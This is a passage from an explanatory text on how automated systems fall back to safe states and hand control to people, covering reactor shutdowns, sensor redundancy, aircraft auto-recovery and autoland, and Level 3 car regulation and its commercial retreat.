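Keeping operators engaged does not help them stop a very fast failure that comes without warning. Bainbridge's example of a very fast failure was in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor. If there are no earlier signs, an operator who has been controlling the plant all morning knows no more about the failure than one who has only been watching, and neither can act in time. Reactors therefore shut down automatically. When a reading passes a set limit, the protection system releases the control rods, and the chain reaction stops within seconds.

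German nuclear engineers go further with a "30-minute rule", which requires automatic systems to handle the first half hour of any accident covered by the plant's design without help from the operators. The operators may still have to act after that, but by then they have had time to find out what happened. In the HEART example, having enough time sharply cut the estimated chance of error.

When a system shuts a plant down automatically for safety, each false alarm stops a healthy plant. If each stop costs $100,000 and the system trips wrongly four times a year, false alarms cost $400,000 a year, which gives managers a strong incentive to loosen the limits or bypass a sensor.

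### A ladder of fallbacks

Most systems have more than one way to stop. For an automated car, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot. Any of these can count as a minimal risk condition. Engineers can rank them by how good a place they leave the car in. The lower-ranked options need fewer working parts, so the software should choose the highest-ranked one the car can still manage. A car that has lost one camera may still be able to drive slowly to the next exit, while a car that has lost its steering can only brake where it is.

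Robots need a similar ladder of fallbacks, but it is harder to design. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan. They list recovery, safe termination and human assistance as the possible responses. Even stopping can be dangerous if, for example, a robot arm is holding a pan of hot oil.

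The ladder also makes a staged handover possible. The machine sends a request for help early, while it is still in control, and makes the request more insistent if nobody responds. If there is still no response, the machine moves down to a rung that needs no person, so a slow response leads to an unplanned stop instead of a crash.

### Keeping control after a fault

To get down the ladder, a system has to keep working after something has broken. Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if a fault leaves it in a harmless state, and *fail-operational* if it keeps working. Two sensors are enough for a fail-safe system. After the 737 MAX accidents, Boeing changed MCAS to compare the aircraft's two angle sensors and stay off if they disagree, which is acceptable because pilots can fly without MCAS. When a function has to continue, two sensors are too few, because the computer can't tell which one is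 wrong. With three, it can follow the two that agree.

Suppose each of three sensors has a probability p of failing in any hour. The system loses its majority when two fail, which has a probability of about 3p², or 3 in 100 million if p is 1 in 10,000. But this assumes that the sensors fail independently. If 1 per cent of failures hit all three at once, the chance of losing them together is 1 in a million, more than 30 times larger. An Airbus A330 has three airspeed probes, but the ice that disconnected the autopilot of Air France 447 was a shared cause of this kind, so a fourth identical probe would have done little to help.

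A backup that only has to stop the car can be much simpler than the system it replaces. If it fails once in 1,000 hours of use and takes one minute to stop the car, it has a 1 in 60,000 chance of failing during that minute.

An automatic backup has to work when it is needed, but one that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing, much as people's skills decay without practice. If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per hour and technicians test the backup every T hours, a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The backup is therefore out of order λT/2 of the time. With one hidden fault per 100,000 hours, that is 4.4 per cent with a yearly test and 0.4 per cent with a monthly one. Machines can be tested more often than people. A car can test its spare brake circuit every time it starts, but an airline can't put a pilot through a simulator session before every flight.

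Redundancy can also hide a first fault, because the system keeps running normally and the operator may not realise that no spare remains. The system should alert the operator to that fault and prompt a repair, or begin a handover, while there is no urgency.

### Aircraft that save themselves

The US Air Force began fitting an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When there is almost no time left to avoid hitting the ground, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot. Its developers ranked avoiding collisions third among their priorities, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

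In May 2016 a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him to recover, but no warning or training could have helped him while he was unconscious. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness.

By mid-2019 the Air Force credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven incidents. A count of saves is often weak evidence because the person might have recovered anyway, but an unconscious pilot in a steep dive is very unlikely to recover without help. The count doesn't show how often the system failed to prevent a crash. The system also can't protect a pilot from an obstacle missing from the map.

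Auto GCAS acts for a few seconds, but Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for light aircraft, can fly the rest of the journey. A pilot or passenger can press a button to start it, or it can start by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot seems incapacitated. It then chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts the plan by radio and lands. According to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, more than 1,700 aircraft carry it. Garmin introduced the system in 2019 and says the first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025.

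That day a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. The system landed the plane safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, while its radio messages reported "pilot incapacitation". The operator later said that this was wrong, and that both pilots were conscious and had decided to leave the system on because they were in icy cloud over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. According to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the Federal Aviation Administration said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control.

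The landing shows that the system can work outside a test flight, but it is weak evidence of how often it will. At the 95 per cent confidence level, a single success is consistent with a success rate as low as 5 per cent. The pilots might also have landed safely without the system.

The crew's decision to leave the system on may be more informative. They stayed ready to take over if it malfunctioned, which made them the backup again, but they were alert, knew about the emergency and had about 20 minutes. The operator also cited the system's all-or-nothing design as a reason for leaving it on. A crew that wants help with the flying but wants to choose the airport has to switch the whole system off.

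### Ten seconds on the motorway

Level 3 cars offer a larger test, because ordinary drivers use them and the law sets a warning time. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads. Its maximum speed rose from 60 to 130 km/h in January 2023.

When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a takeover request and keeps driving. It must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop itself, but it has to wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins. It then switches on its hazard lights and slows in its lane, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. If there is a severe fault, the car may begin the stop immediately. If a crash is imminent, the system must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

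In the lognormal example, 0.3 per cent of drivers need more than 10 seconds to take over. Under the regulation, their cars would brake instead of continuing with nobody driving.

Ten seconds is a long way at motorway speed, though.

| Speed | Distance covered in 10 seconds | Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 520 m |

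A car can give this much notice of something on its map, such as the end of the permitted road, but it probably can't recognise a stationary lorry half a kilometre ahead. At 130 km/h the car must handle the lorry by itself, so the higher speed depends more on better automation than on a more attentive driver.

### Why carmakers withdrew Level 3

Mercedes began offering a Level 3 option on the S-Class and EQS in 2022, and BMW introduced one on the 7 Series in March 2024. These were the only cars available with such an option in early 2026, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW's system cost €6,000 and worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. BMWBLOG reports that it did not work in construction zones, at toll plazas, or in rainy or wintry weather below 3°C.

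BMW has dropped its Level 3 option from the updated 7 Series. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would pursue it if a viable business emerged. In April, S&P Global (2026) expected Mercedes to leave its system out of the updated S-Class and EQS, even though Mercedes had raised the system's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h. Stellantis had shelved its programme in 2025. BMW and Mercedes are concentrating on more capable Level 2 systems.

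The makers' reasons were commercial. *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), from the analyst firm TechInsights, argues that BMW had also managed the handover problem rather than solved it. At 60 km/h in a traffic jam, stopping in the lane is close to normal driving, so an unresponsive driver is a small problem. But the same limits make the system hard to sell for an extra €6,000, because drivers can look away only in traffic jams and good weather. Returning to Level 2 brings back the supervising driver, and in the Volvo experiments some drivers in that role hit an obstacle while looking straight at it.

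Elsewhere, Level 3 is still being introduced. In December 2025 China approved its first two Level 3 models, from Changan and BAIC's Arcfox brand, for limited use on designated roads. People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* gives the top speeds as 80 km/h in Beijing and 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing. Drivers may look away briefly but may not leave the seat, unfasten the belt or close their eyes for long. If they do, the car issues a takeover request that they must answer immediately, which is hard for a driver who has dozed off.

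Volkswagen began Level 3 tests in Hefei, China, in October 2026 and aims to deliver cars in 2027, according to Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026). General Motors plans to launch a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

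### What the new UN rules require

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted broader rules for automated driving, as two parallel regulations under separate treaties. Neither has changed national law yet. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object to the first, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, which will come into force unless more than a fifth of them object. The second is a global technical regulation that each country must write into its own law, and the law firm Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't do so.

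The rules distinguish systems that need a fallback user from systems that don't. According to AUTOCRYPT's summary, *The UN GTR for ADS*, a system that needs a fallback user must check that the user is ready before it hands over control. If the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new term for a minimal risk condition.

The draft of the global regulation set no numerical performance limits, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It relied on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It also required manufacturers to pass audits of how they manage safety and to report dangerous events after the cars are on the road. A manufacturer could tailor its warning time to the road and the driver, which might be safer than one figure for every car. But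 a safety case is harder for a regulator to check than a 10-second minimum, because judging it takes expertise and access to the manufacturer's data.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group have proposed that a car should go straight to a safe stop when there isn't enough time for a handover. Their proposal would also require a driver to be in a physical position to operate the controls, while the present wording requires only contact with the steering wheel.

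### When stopping is not safe

A stopped car can block an ambulance, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco power cut, and on a motorway other traffic can hit it. The new rules do not define an unsafe place to stop. In a proposal on reporting, SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that makers need not report a successful stop in a dangerous location. Regulators could therefore receive many records of successful fallbacks and learn little about how many ended in a live traffic lane.

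A safe stop also depends on the car's software correctly identifying what has happened. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. The manoeuvre was meant to reduce risk, but staying still would have been safer.

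Some systems are never safe to leave unattended, even when shut down. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 megawatts just after shutdown and about 15 megawatts after one day, so it needs cooling long after the chain reaction has stopped. At Fukushima in March 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then flooded the backup generators, cooling failed, and the fuel in all three reactors melted.

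Extra time doesn't help people who misunderstand the problem. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and emergency pumps began supplying cooling water. Diagnosis was left to the operators, whose instruments misled them into thinking the system held too much water, so they cut back the flow. Part of the core melted over the next few hours.

Automatic protection can also destabilize a larger system. On 28 April 2025, as voltage rose on the Spanish grid, power stations disconnected to prevent damage. Each disconnection made sense for the individual station, but together they helped cause a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal. Anyone designing a fallback for one machine has to consider what happens if every similar machine uses it at once.

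People still do the work before and after an emergency. Engineers choose the limits and the order of the fallbacks, often years in advance, and technicians maintain spare parts that the system almost never uses. The repair shop that miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor was doing this kind of work. After a failure, somebody has to decide when it is safe to start again. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that enters a safe mode when it fails, while a person authorises the restart.

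These jobs allow time to consult a manual or call a colleague, so they depend less on quick reactions and current situation awareness. They still depend on diagnosis and knowledge of the system, which people lose without practice. Spanish and Portuguese grid operators worked into the early hours of 29 April to restore power one section at a time. Most had probably only done this in exercises before.
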